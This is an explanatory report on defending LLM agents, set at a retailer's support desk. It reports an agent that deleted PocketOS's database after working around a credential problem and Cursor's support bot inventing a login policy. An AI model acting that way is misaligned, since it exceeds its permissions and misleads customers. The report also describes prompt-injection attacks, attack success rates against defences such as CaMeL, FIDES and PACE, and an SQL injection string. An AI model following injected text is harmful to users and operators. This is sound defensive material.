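This check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result. After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user or send the agent an error message.

Different tasks need different rules, and nobody could write a set by hand for every request to a general assistant. Progent therefore has a language model write the first set from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. This could let a misleading document talk the model into loosening the rules, so a second check compares the old rules with the new. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that the rules P allow. Progent applies a change from P to P′ automatically only if

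A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not. Any other change needs approval. The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula. Here it looks for a call that the new rules allow and the old ones block.

Suppose the rules for the lamp ticket allow a refund of up to $40 on that order. Also requiring the original card narrows the rules, so that change takes effect at once. Raising the limit to $400 would allow refunds that the old rules blocked, such as one for $41, so someone has to approve that change.

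Deployers can also write fixed rules that Progent applies before those for the task. If the fixed rules forbid a call, it stays forbidden. If they allow it, Progent never applies the task's rules to it. If they don't mention it, the task's rules apply and may allow it. Shi and colleagues claim that the combined rules can never allow more than the fixed ones do, but this does not follow from their procedure. Deployers should therefore write all their prohibitions into the fixed rules and use fixed rules that allow calls sparingly.

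### How well Progent works

Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection on two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents handle banking, travel, office work and Slack messages, while an attacker hides instructions in the data that the agents' tools return. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents remained about as good at their real tasks. On Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

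In these tests, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ran the agents and wrote the rules. Newer models have less to gain from Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without it, and 0.5% with it.

The main results do not depend on the approval step, because the researchers had Progent approve every change automatically to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the first set of rules, which on its own reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first set and every change that loosened it. But the researchers assumed this reviewer would recognise and reject a malicious recipient, so the result is a best case. Only 6% of changes loosened the rules and would have needed approval.

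*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises three objections to Progent: it doesn't cover harmful text, people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and hostile tool results may cause an update to loosen the rules. The third objection is serious if a deployer approves changes automatically, but much less so if a competent person reviews each loosening. Shi and colleagues concede the first objection and add that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. They removed two such attacks from AgentDojo, both of which steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel.

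For the retailer, these results show that rules on tool calls can stop most injected actions with little disruption to ordinary work. They don't show how many honest mistakes such rules would prevent, because the benchmarks measured attacks. The next section covers rules that depend on where the data in a call came from.

Progent would also have been poorly suited to protecting PocketOS. The agent used a command line, where it could write any request, so a rule about a "delete volume" tool would never have applied. A rule on the command line would have had to cover every way of writing the request. Railway's API was the better enforcement point (a place where software can refuse an action before it takes effect), because every deletion had to pass through it.

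### The retailer's permissions

The retailer's agent has no command line and few tools, so employees can write its permissions by hand rather than have a model generate them.

| Tool or data | What the workflow may do | Limit | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Read a copy | This customer's orders, without addresses | Database |
| Courier's tracking notes | Read | Parcels from those orders | Harness |
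| Refunds | Request | The refund rules, and $5,000 an hour in total | Payment service |
| Email | Send | One per ticket, to the address on the customer's account | Mail server |
| Public notices | Publish | Region and length of delay only, 30 a day | Website |
| Customer accounts | Nothing | | Database |
| Backups | Nothing | | Separate account |

The rule for a parcel that never arrived might look like this:

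```
ALLOW a refund IF
    the order belongs to the customer on this ticket
    AND the item is part of that order
    AND the item was due at least 3 days ago
    AND the courier has recorded no delivery
    AND the amount is more than $0
    AND the amount is no more than
        the price paid minus earlier refunds on the item
    AND the money goes back to the original payment method
    AND the amount is no more than $100
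    AND this hour's refunds, including this one,
        come to no more than $5,000

PASS TO AN EMPLOYEE IF
    only the $100 condition fails

OTHERWISE REFUSE
```

Returned and damaged goods would need rules of their own. Before switching this one on, the retailer should try it on calls for which it knows the right answer:

| Requested refund | Result |
|---|---|
| $40 for the missing lamp, to the original card | Allowed |
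| Another $40 for the same lamp | Refused, because nothing remains to refund |
| $400 for the lamp | Refused |
| $40 to a different card | Refused |
| $150 for a chair that arrived last week | Refused |
| $150 for a chair that never arrived | Passed to an employee |

Progent's conditions can refer only to the arguments of the call. The harness could write the lamp's order number, the $40 limit and the original card into the rules for this ticket. But earlier refunds and the hourly total can change while the agent is working, so the payment service has to check both when it pays. It must also make these checks and record the refund in a single operation. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, the service could find no earlier refund for either and pay both.

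### What the limits cost

Some refusals will be wrong. If the courier's note falsely records the lamp as delivered, the rule blocks a refund that the retailer owes. The records show this as a refused call followed by a manual refund for the same order. If this happened on 50 tickets a day and each took six minutes, employees would spend five hours a day on them. The retailer should count these cases separately for each condition to find out which one is too strict. Some customers will give up without complaining, so the retailer should also check a sample of unchallenged refusals.

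Coarse limits make this problem worse. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with other defences, including one that removed whole tools from the agent before it started work. That defence harmed ordinary tasks more than Progent did and stopped fewer attacks, because it could only block a tool completely or allow every use of it.

When Progent refuses a tool call, its default message tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments" and carry on. This helps the agent finish legitimate tasks, but at PocketOS the damage began when an agent looked for a way around a credential problem. On a support desk, it is safer to end the run after a refusal and give the ticket to an employee.

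Permissions also tend to grow, because each wrongly blocked ticket is a reason to add an exception and nobody complains about exceptions that are no longer useful. For example, a manager might leave automatic refunds on after a courier strike. The retailer can find unused permissions by comparing those it has granted with those that appear in the last 90 days of traces. With the same check, PocketOS would have found that a token used only to change domains could also delete databases. The retailer can also give each exception an expiry date, so that someone has to justify keeping it.

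Progent's guarantee does not prevent this growth, because it only stops the rules from loosening between approvals. Approvals could also become a burden. If each of the retailer's 10,000 daily tickets led to one rule change and 6% of the changes needed approval, employees would face 600 requests a day and might start approving them without reading them. A later section covers human approval.

Wrong actions that the rules permit are the hardest of these problems to see, because no refusal appears in the log. Suppose the courier left the lamp with a neighbour and recorded nothing. The agent requests $40, the request meets every condition, and the retailer pays money it does not owe. PocketOS's deletion also passed its only check, because the token was valid and allowed the request. An agent can misuse predefined tools too, although Abdelwahab claims that one confined to Railway's predefined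 tools cannot "go rogue".

Evidence of these mistakes is usually outside the permission system and may arrive late. The courier may correct its record a week after the refund, or the customer may write that the neighbour had the lamp. The retailer could compare each month's refunds with the courier's latest records and have an employee review every refund for a parcel that has since turned up.

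## Keeping untrusted text from triggering actions

The retailer's refund rule checks the order, the amount and the card, but not what led the agent to request the refund. The agent may have applied the retailer's policy or followed a sentence that a stranger put in a ticket. Several recent designs for agents block an action if outside text led to it.

### Why models follow text they should only read

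In a prompt injection, the model follows an instruction that no authorised person gave. On the support desk, such an instruction could appear in a customer's message or in the courier's notes. The harness puts this text in the same prompt as the retailer's instructions, and the model processes everything as one sequence.

Simon Willison, a programmer, named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Developers prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of a command before inserting anyone's input. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that this works because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from values. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.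 *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that models of the current design cannot prevent every injection, but the proof does not show how often attacks succeed.

Training and filters make attacks less likely to work. But Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails as security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study that tested twelve published defences against attackers who knew how they worked. Most failed more than 90% of the time. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in programming tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A hundred attempts would be easy to miss on a desk that handles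 10,000 tickets a day.

Injection is most dangerous when one workflow combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send something out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker has little to steal without private data, and can't receive it unless the workflow can send it out. The support workflow has all three, since it looks up orders, reads tickets and sends emails. However, the trifecta describes data theft, and an attacker who wants a refund paid into the wrong account needs only a ticket and an agent that can request payments.

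### Six patterns and what they give up

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that injected text will sometimes fool the model. Their principle is that untrusted input, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can guarantee this with current models, so each of their six patterns limits the kinds of tasks the agent can do.

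| Pattern | What injected text cannot do | What it can still do | Work the pattern rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Reach the model through a tool's results | Make the model pick the wrong action, if the text is in the request itself | Requests that nobody put on the list |
| Plan-then-execute: the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Add or replace a step | Change the content of a step, such as the body of an email | Tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds |
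| Map-reduce: a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Affect how the agent treats other documents | Produce a wrong answer about its own document | Tasks that do not divide into one small question per document |
| Dual LLM: a privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads outside text | Reach the model that calls tools | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model extracts | Plans that change freely with what the text says |
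| Code-then-execute: the model writes a complete program, which then runs on the outside data | Change the program | Corrupt the values that the program handles | Tasks that the model cannot turn into a program in advance |
| Context-minimisation: the system removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Shape the final reply | Influence the query | Replies that depend on how the user worded the message |

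The third column matters as much as the second. Suppose an assistant plans to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can change what the email says, though not who receives it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that hostile data can corrupt the details of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction.

Some of the remaining harm is tolerable. If a separate copy of a model checks whether each file is an invoice, a malicious file can at worst be wrongly accepted as one. The attacker could achieve the same by sending an ordinary fake invoice.

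One of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' ten case studies is a furniture retailer's support chatbot. They treat the customer's message as the main risk, since the customer may be hostile or may have been tricked into pasting harmful text. They recommend the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns, and a check that stops one customer's session from reaching another's orders. They consider injection through the chatbot's reference data unlikely, because that data comes from inside the company. The lamp retailer also reads a courier's notes, so it needs protection against text from third parties as well as from customers.

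### CaMeL: a program built from the request

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, combines the dual-model and code patterns and fixes a flaw in the dual-model pattern. The quarantined model can't call a tool, but an attacker can still make it extract the wrong email address, which the privileged model will then use without seeing it. Willison, who proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023, credits CaMeL's designers with finding the flaw.

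Suppose a support manager types "Send the customer on ticket 5512 her receipt". The privileged model sees only this request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

```
ticket  = read_ticket(5512)
address = quarantined_model("Find the customer's email address", ticket)
receipt = read_receipt(5512)
send_email(to = address, attachment = receipt)
```

Software called an interpreter then runs the program. It tags each value with its source and who may read it, and tracks which values came from which others. The ticket is untrusted, so the address taken from it is untrusted too. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy that emails may go only to trusted recipients. The address fails this check, so the interpreter prompts the manager to approve it. If the program had taken the address from the customer's account record,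 the email would have gone out without needing approval.

The privileged model never receives the ticket, and Willison points out that a smaller model on the user's computer could read it in quarantine. The retailer could then avoid sending any tickets to the outside provider.

Someone still has to write the policies for these agents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of such agents, proves that changing untrusted data can't alter any value that is treated as trusted. In its CaMeL-style example, the policy requires a trusted subject and body but allows a recipient address extracted from an untrusted email. The theorem still holds, but an attacker could choose where the email goes because the policy checks the wrong fields.

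### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches a two-part label to every piece of data. The integrity part marks the data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read it.

When software or a model derives new data from several sources, FIDES combines their labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔. For integrity,

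T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U.

One untrusted source therefore makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, the combined label includes only the readers allowed to see every source. If the customer and the support staff may read an order record, but only the staff may read an internal fraud flag, only the staff may read a text based on both. FIDES gives a model's output the combined label of everything in its prompt, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the output.

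Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state the blocking rule compactly. Let ℓ be the label of the text in which the model decided to call a tool, and let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the labels of the call's arguments. The policy sets a limit π for the decision and πᵢ for each argument. The call may run only if

ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i,

where ⊑ means "is no more restricted than". Trusted data meets a limit of U, but untrusted data does not meet a limit of T.

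Most tools need one of two policies. For a consequential action such as a payment, the decision to act and every argument that matters must be trusted. For a message, every recipient must be permitted to read the data it contains. The second policy doesn't prevent injection, but it limits the damage because an injected instruction can't send data to anyone who isn't permitted to read it.

If a ticket went straight into the prompt, everything the model produced afterwards would be untrusted, and the agent could never pay a refund. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next step, sees only the variable's name and has three options:

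- It can pass the variable to another tool unopened.
- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents.
- It can open the variable, after which its own context counts as untrusted.

The planner can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or a choice from a short list. FIDES records this restriction in the label, and a policy may accept such an answer where it would reject free text. A choice from four options carries at most two bits of information, which is too little to contain an instruction.

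### A refund to a new account

CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's request as trusted. A support desk can't do this, because its users are customers, and someone who has broken into a customer's email account can also write to the desk. The trusted request therefore has to be the retailer's standing instruction to handle each ticket under the refund policy, and the ticket has to be treated as untrusted.

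Suppose someone submits a ticket saying that a $40 lamp never arrived and asking for the refund to go to a new bank account. The harness identifies the lamp order from the customer's account.

| Value | Source | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to handle the ticket | Retailer | T |
| Ticket text | Whoever wrote the ticket | U, hidden in a variable |
| New account number | Quarantined model, from the ticket | T ⊔ U = U |
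| Order number, price and original card | Order database | T |
| Delivery status | Courier's tracking system, which the retailer trusts | T |

The planner has not opened the ticket, so its decision to request a refund is trusted. It requests $40 for the lamp, payable to the account number in the variable. The refund policy requires a trusted account, but this one is labeled U, so the harness blocks the call before it reaches the payment service, however convincing the ticket was.

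In the legitimate case, the planner has the quarantined model classify the ticket as a missing parcel, a damaged item, a return or something else. The model returns "missing parcel". This answer comes from untrusted text, but the retailer's policy accepts a choice from these four categories as a reason to consider a refund. The planner then requests a $40 refund for the lamp to the original card. The order, amount and card are all trusted, so the call passes and goes on to the payment service's own checks.

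If the planner had opened the ticket, the policy would have blocked both refunds, including the one the retailer owes. Blocking legitimate actions is the main practical drawback of labels, and with a badly designed agent it would happen on every ticket.

The permission rule in the previous section would also have stopped the payment, because it allows refunds only to the original payment method. Labels are more useful when the retailer can't list the right values in advance. For example, the retailer can't list every sentence that a public notice must not contain. But an order record's readers are the customer and the support staff, while a public notice's audience is everyone, so R ⊆ S fails for any notice based on that record.

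### What the defences achieve and cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which Progent's developers also used. Costa's team counted the tasks completed when there was no attack and, separately, the attacks that succeeded. The completion figures below are averages of the published rates for the benchmark's four settings.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
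| Ordinary agent | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES with checks switched off | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES with checks | 50.0% | 0 |

FIDES completes about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Many of the lost tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. The paper's headline figure, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, compares the second row with the fourth. A better model helps. With OpenAI's o1 and the checks switched off, FIDES came within 6.3% of the ordinary agent.

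The zeros need qualification because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use, and a real deployer has no such list. They also reviewed the results by hand and excluded attacks that only changed the wording of a text. They say that calls to the quarantined model increase delay and token use (tokens are the units of text that providers bill for), but they did not measure either increase.

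Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attacks of the kind it covers succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. A retailer that pays its provider $100 a day for an undefended agent would therefore pay between $273 and $282 with CaMeL.

Kolluri and colleagues, a team that overlaps with FIDES's, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defences because an unprotected agent in practice has to ask a person before each consequential action, while the benchmark lets it act freely. In their tests with o3-mini, the unprotected agent finished 24.3% of tasks without needing any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA, their improved version of it.

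PRUDENTIA gives the planner the labels and policies so it can avoid steps that would fail. PRUDENTIA can also prompt a person to endorse a whole document as trusted. For an email with ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but a careless endorsement would let through any injected instruction in the email.

Two later results are less favourable. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran several defences with newer models, using the most successful group of attacks in each benchmark. With GPT-5.6 Luna, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 36.1% of the time against CaMeL, and the agent completed 57.0% of the tasks. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, attacks succeeded 23.8% of the time against FIDES, compared with 4.8% against no defence.

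These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Kolluri and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on WASP with PRUDENTIA and state that FIDES performs similarly there. A defence that hides all user-written text should not make an agent easier to attack, so the rerun probably used different labels or policies, or counted success differently. Li and colleagues were also comparing competitors with their own system. The reruns suggest that deployers can't assume that installing the software will give them the published protection.

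Nearly all these tests also used fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that earlier defences looked strong on fixed sets too, until attackers adapted to them. They tried a hand-written adaptive attack on Progent with a small model, and it did no better than the standard attacks, but they describe this as a single small data point.

### PACE and IntentCap

PACE, published in October 2026, checks each tool call immediately before it runs. It freezes the call's arguments so that nothing can change them after the check, and looks up where each one came from. It then makes two checks:

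- The path check looks for a recorded route from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect.
- The effect check compares what the call would do with what the user's authenticated request authorises, including the resource, the arguments and the budget.

CaMeL and FIDES assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. PACE considers the case where an attacker wrote them, which matters to a deployer that installs tools from a public marketplace.

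PACE also blocks less legitimate work. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AgentDojo, it lowered the share of tasks completed only from 73.8% to 72.1%, while cutting the success rate of the strongest attacks from 100% to 8.1%. Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. In a smaller adaptive test, attackers succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without PACE and on none with it. With only 30 targets, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

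Li and colleagues also tested the system with its parts switched on and off, using Qwen-3.8-27B on a subset of tasks. The path check alone stopped every AgentDojo attack but cut task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%. The full system completed 67.2% of tasks, largely because it can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check authorises it. On AgentDyn, another benchmark in the same test, the full system halved task completion, from 66.7% to 33.3%. The claim that PACE lowers task completion by at most three percentage points therefore holds for the full benchmarks but not for this subset.

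Restoring blocked calls also weakens the guarantee. The proof that untrusted data cannot reach an unsafe effect covers a stricter version of PACE that Li and colleagues did not test, so a deployer cannot claim both the proof and the measured performance for the same configuration.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, which distinguishes four sources of text instead of just trusted and untrusted: the user's request, workflow instructions, tool definitions and whatever the agent encounters while working. Only one source may fill each field of an action. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named code repository. The PDFs may supply the table values but never the repository's name, even if hidden text in one of them names another repository.

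A language model proposes a short-lived permission for each action, and ordinary code checks that every field came from its proper source. The permission can narrow what the user authorised but never widen it. For the lamp refund, the retailer could assign the fields like this:

| Field of the refund request | Only permitted source |
|---|---|
| Order | Customer's logged-in account |
| Amount and card | Order database |
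| Maximum amount | Refund policy |
| Reason, for the records | Ticket |

These rules also prevent accidents. If the agent mistook a phone number in the ticket for an order number, the request would fail.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source, the checker accepted 94% of the actions it should have refused. This supports keeping the sources apart, but the replay did not involve live agents. Zheng and colleagues leave the success rate of real attacks, the added delay and attacks on the labelling itself to future work.

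The retailer probably doesn't need any of these systems in full. Its tickets fall into a few types, so its employees can write a program for each type, and the model only has to classify the ticket and draft the reply. They can then implement the table above in a few lines of code in the harness. A general assistant that receives a different request every time needs a planner like CaMeL's or FIDES's more than the retailer does.

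### What these designs do not stop

Every design depends on correct labels. A retailer might label its whole order database as trusted, even though it may contain delivery instructions that customers typed at checkout. Those instructions would then reach the planner as trusted text. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats a missing label as trusted. The retailer should therefore list who can write to each field and treat every unlabelled field as untrusted.

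Injected text can still change what a customer reads. If the quarantined model drafts the reply, a sentence in the courier's notes could make the reply offer a free replacement or include a harmful link. The retailer could require the body of every email to come only from trusted sources, but then no reply could draw on the ticket or the notes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three main gaps in CaMeL: manipulated output, trust in the initial prompt, and side channels, which reveal information indirectly. For instance, someone who can see which tools an agent calls may be able to infer what it read.

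Labeling a ticket also doesn't verify the customer's claim. If a customer has the lamp but says it never arrived, the quarantined model will correctly label her ticket as a missing parcel.

The designs also don't prevent mistakes based on trusted data. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a payment suspicious from its size, without reading the description, and changed the password. FIDES allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced the decision. Likewise, if the courier left the lamp with a neighbour and recorded nothing, every label in the refund request would still be T.

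## Controlling how outputs are used, sent to customers and published

Labels and permissions limit what can lead an agent to act, but the retailer also has to control how the agent's text is used. On the lamp ticket, the words "missing parcel" might determine which refund rule applies, add to a suspicion that the customer is lying, and appear in the email she receives. Each use can go wrong in a different way, so each needs its own check, even when the text is the same.

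| Use of the output | Typical fault | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Input to other software | The text runs as a command, or a wrong value looks like a right one | Fixed formats, validation and parameterised queries |
| Grounds for a decision about a person | A customer or employee suffers because of a wrong rating | A person who can look at other evidence and change the decision |
| Message to a customer | The message promises something the retailer does not offer | Amounts and promises that come from the order system |
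| Public post | A false or harmful statement spreads before anyone can withdraw it | A draft that only a separate account can publish |

### Input to other software

The agent's refund request is a tool call, so it has a fixed format, with named fields and a permitted type of value in each:

```
{"order": "70318", "reason": "missing parcel", "amount": 40.00}
```

Many providers can enforce such a format while the model generates text, by blocking at each step any continuation that would break it. The amount will then always be a number, but it may be the wrong one, since $400 fits the format as well as $40 does.

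Validation compares the values with facts from outside the output, as the retailer's refund rule does. If a check fails, the harness should pass the ticket to an employee rather than repair the value itself. If it replaced an unknown order number with the nearest real one, for example, it would eventually refund another customer's order.

Free text needs a different protection, because it can carry an SQL injection even when a model writes it. Say the retailer keeps a table of pending refunds, and the workflow adds the agent's note to each one. A careless programmer might build the database command by joining pieces of text:

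```
"UPDATE refunds SET note = '" + note + "' WHERE order_id = 70318"
```

A customer includes an odd phrase in her message, and the model copies it into the note: `lamp never arrived', amount = '400`. The database then receives this command:

```
UPDATE refunds SET note = 'lamp never arrived', amount = '400'
WHERE order_id = 70318
```

The quotation mark after "arrived" ends the note early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command, which changes the refund from $40 to $400. If the payment service checked the amount only before this command ran, it will pay $400. A filter for harmful language would find nothing wrong with the note. Harmless notes can fail too, because the apostrophe in "didn't arrive" would also end the text early, and the database would reject the command.

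A parameterised query prevents both faults:

```
UPDATE refunds SET note = ? WHERE order_id = ?
```

A model's text needs the same care as text that a stranger types into a form. When the program saves that text to a database, it sends the command and the values separately, so the database stores a customer's odd phrase as a note and never treats it as a command. Web pages and spreadsheets need similar protection, since a browser may run code that a site inserts into a page, and a spreadsheet may treat a cell that starts with an equals sign as a formula.

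### Grounds for a decision about a person

The retailer might also have the agent rate each refund claim for fraud, and stop paying refunds to customers with a high rating. These ratings can be well formed and still do serious harm. If 20 of 2,000 daily claims are false, a model that flags 90% of the false claims and 2% of the honest ones would flag 18 dishonest customers and about 40 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged customers would be honest.

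Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a customer one $40 refund probably falls below that threshold, although a lawyer could argue that it affects her legal right to her money. Barring her from all future refunds is more likely to meet it. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract makes necessary, that a specific law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still give her side, contest the result and demand that a person step in.

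Most disputes about Article 22 concern the word "solely". Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, the article still applies if an employee approves every flag without looking, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. By the same reasoning, a fraud rating that the retailer's staff nearly always follow could count as the decision.

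Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, a California law on decisions about employees, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Before he signed it, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described it in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) as the first such law in the United States. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers any software that issues a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement.

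| | GDPR Article 22 | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Anyone, including customers and employees | Employees |
| Decisions covered | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Discipline and termination |
| Decision by software alone | Forbidden, with three exceptions | Forbidden |
| Decision by software and a person | Outside the article if the person's part is real | If the employer relies mainly on the software, a person must corroborate its output |
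| What the affected person gets | Usually human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | A written notice and, on request, a description of their own data that the software used |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 1 July 2027 |

If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. Once someone shows that the employer used such software, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not mainly rely on the software. The penalty is $500 per violation. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier versions were stronger. They let workers sue for damages and obtain 12 months of their data, whereas the final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

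The corroboration rule also has a gap, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. For example, an employee might refund the lamp by hand a minute before the agent refunds it again. Software that searches for duplicate refunds would flag her, and a reviewer who only counted the refunds on the order would agree. He would discover that the agent made the second payment only if he compared the times or asked her. The retailer's own rule should therefore require at least one source that the software did not use.

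SB 947 does not cover promotions, so it would not apply to a manager who used the support system to rate staff for promotion. In the EU, that use would be high-risk under the AI Act.

### A chatbot's answer about bereavement fares

Most of the retailer's outputs go to customers, who may spend money because of what they read. This happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

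On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars and applied for the refund within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

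Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline also pointed out that the correct information was on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not. The airline also relied on its contract terms, but this defence failed because the airline never produced them.

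He decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, so a false answer alone was not enough. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that he relied on it reasonably, and that this caused him a loss. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care, and it gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A company with records of its checks could at least argue that it had taken reasonable care.

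The tribunal awarded $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. On the decision's own figures, the damages should have been $20 higher, because the tribunal added the two fares up to $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36 and made another $10 error in calculating one reduced fare. The sum is small, but a chatbot can repeat the same answer to thousands of customers.

### A policy that did not exist

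Comparing the answer with Air Canada's bereavement page would have revealed the mistake, but Cursor, the programming tool whose agent deleted PocketOS's database a year later, had no page to compare its answer with.

In April 2025, Cursor's users found that switching between devices logged them out. When some wrote to customer support, an AI system called "Sam" replied by email that this was expected under a new login policy, as Goldman (2025) recounts in *A customer support AI went rogue*. The system had made the policy up. Its email, which eWeek quotes, described one device per subscription as "a core security feature". Some users cancelled their subscriptions before Michael Truell, a co-founder, explained on Reddit that there was no such policy. According to his statement in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the company had changed how it secured logins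 and was investigating whether the change had caused the problem.

A check for contradictions would probably have passed this email, because no document mentioned a device limit. A stricter rule would block any statement of policy that doesn't come from an existing document. The invented policy also hid a real fault, because customers had no reason to report a bug if they believed Sam.

### What courts and regulators have decided since

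A German court reached a similar result to *Moffatt* in 2026. Aesthetify runs a website for a medical practice, and its chatbot told people that the two doctors behind it were specialists in aesthetic medicine, which they were not. A consumer association sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm prohibited the claims. It held that the chatbot was not a third party, whatever data it had learned from (DLA Piper, 2026). As of June, the judgment was not final, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (CMS, 2026).

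Another German court held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI output blindly. Relying on a warning of possible mistakes at the bottom of each email is therefore risky for a retailer.

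In China, by contrast, a chatbot gave a user the wrong location for a university campus, insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the offer did not express legal intent and that the company owed him nothing, as Li (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*. The facts of the cases are fairly similar, but customers expect a shop's support desk to make decisions about refunds, whereas nobody expects an AI company to place bets through its chatbot.

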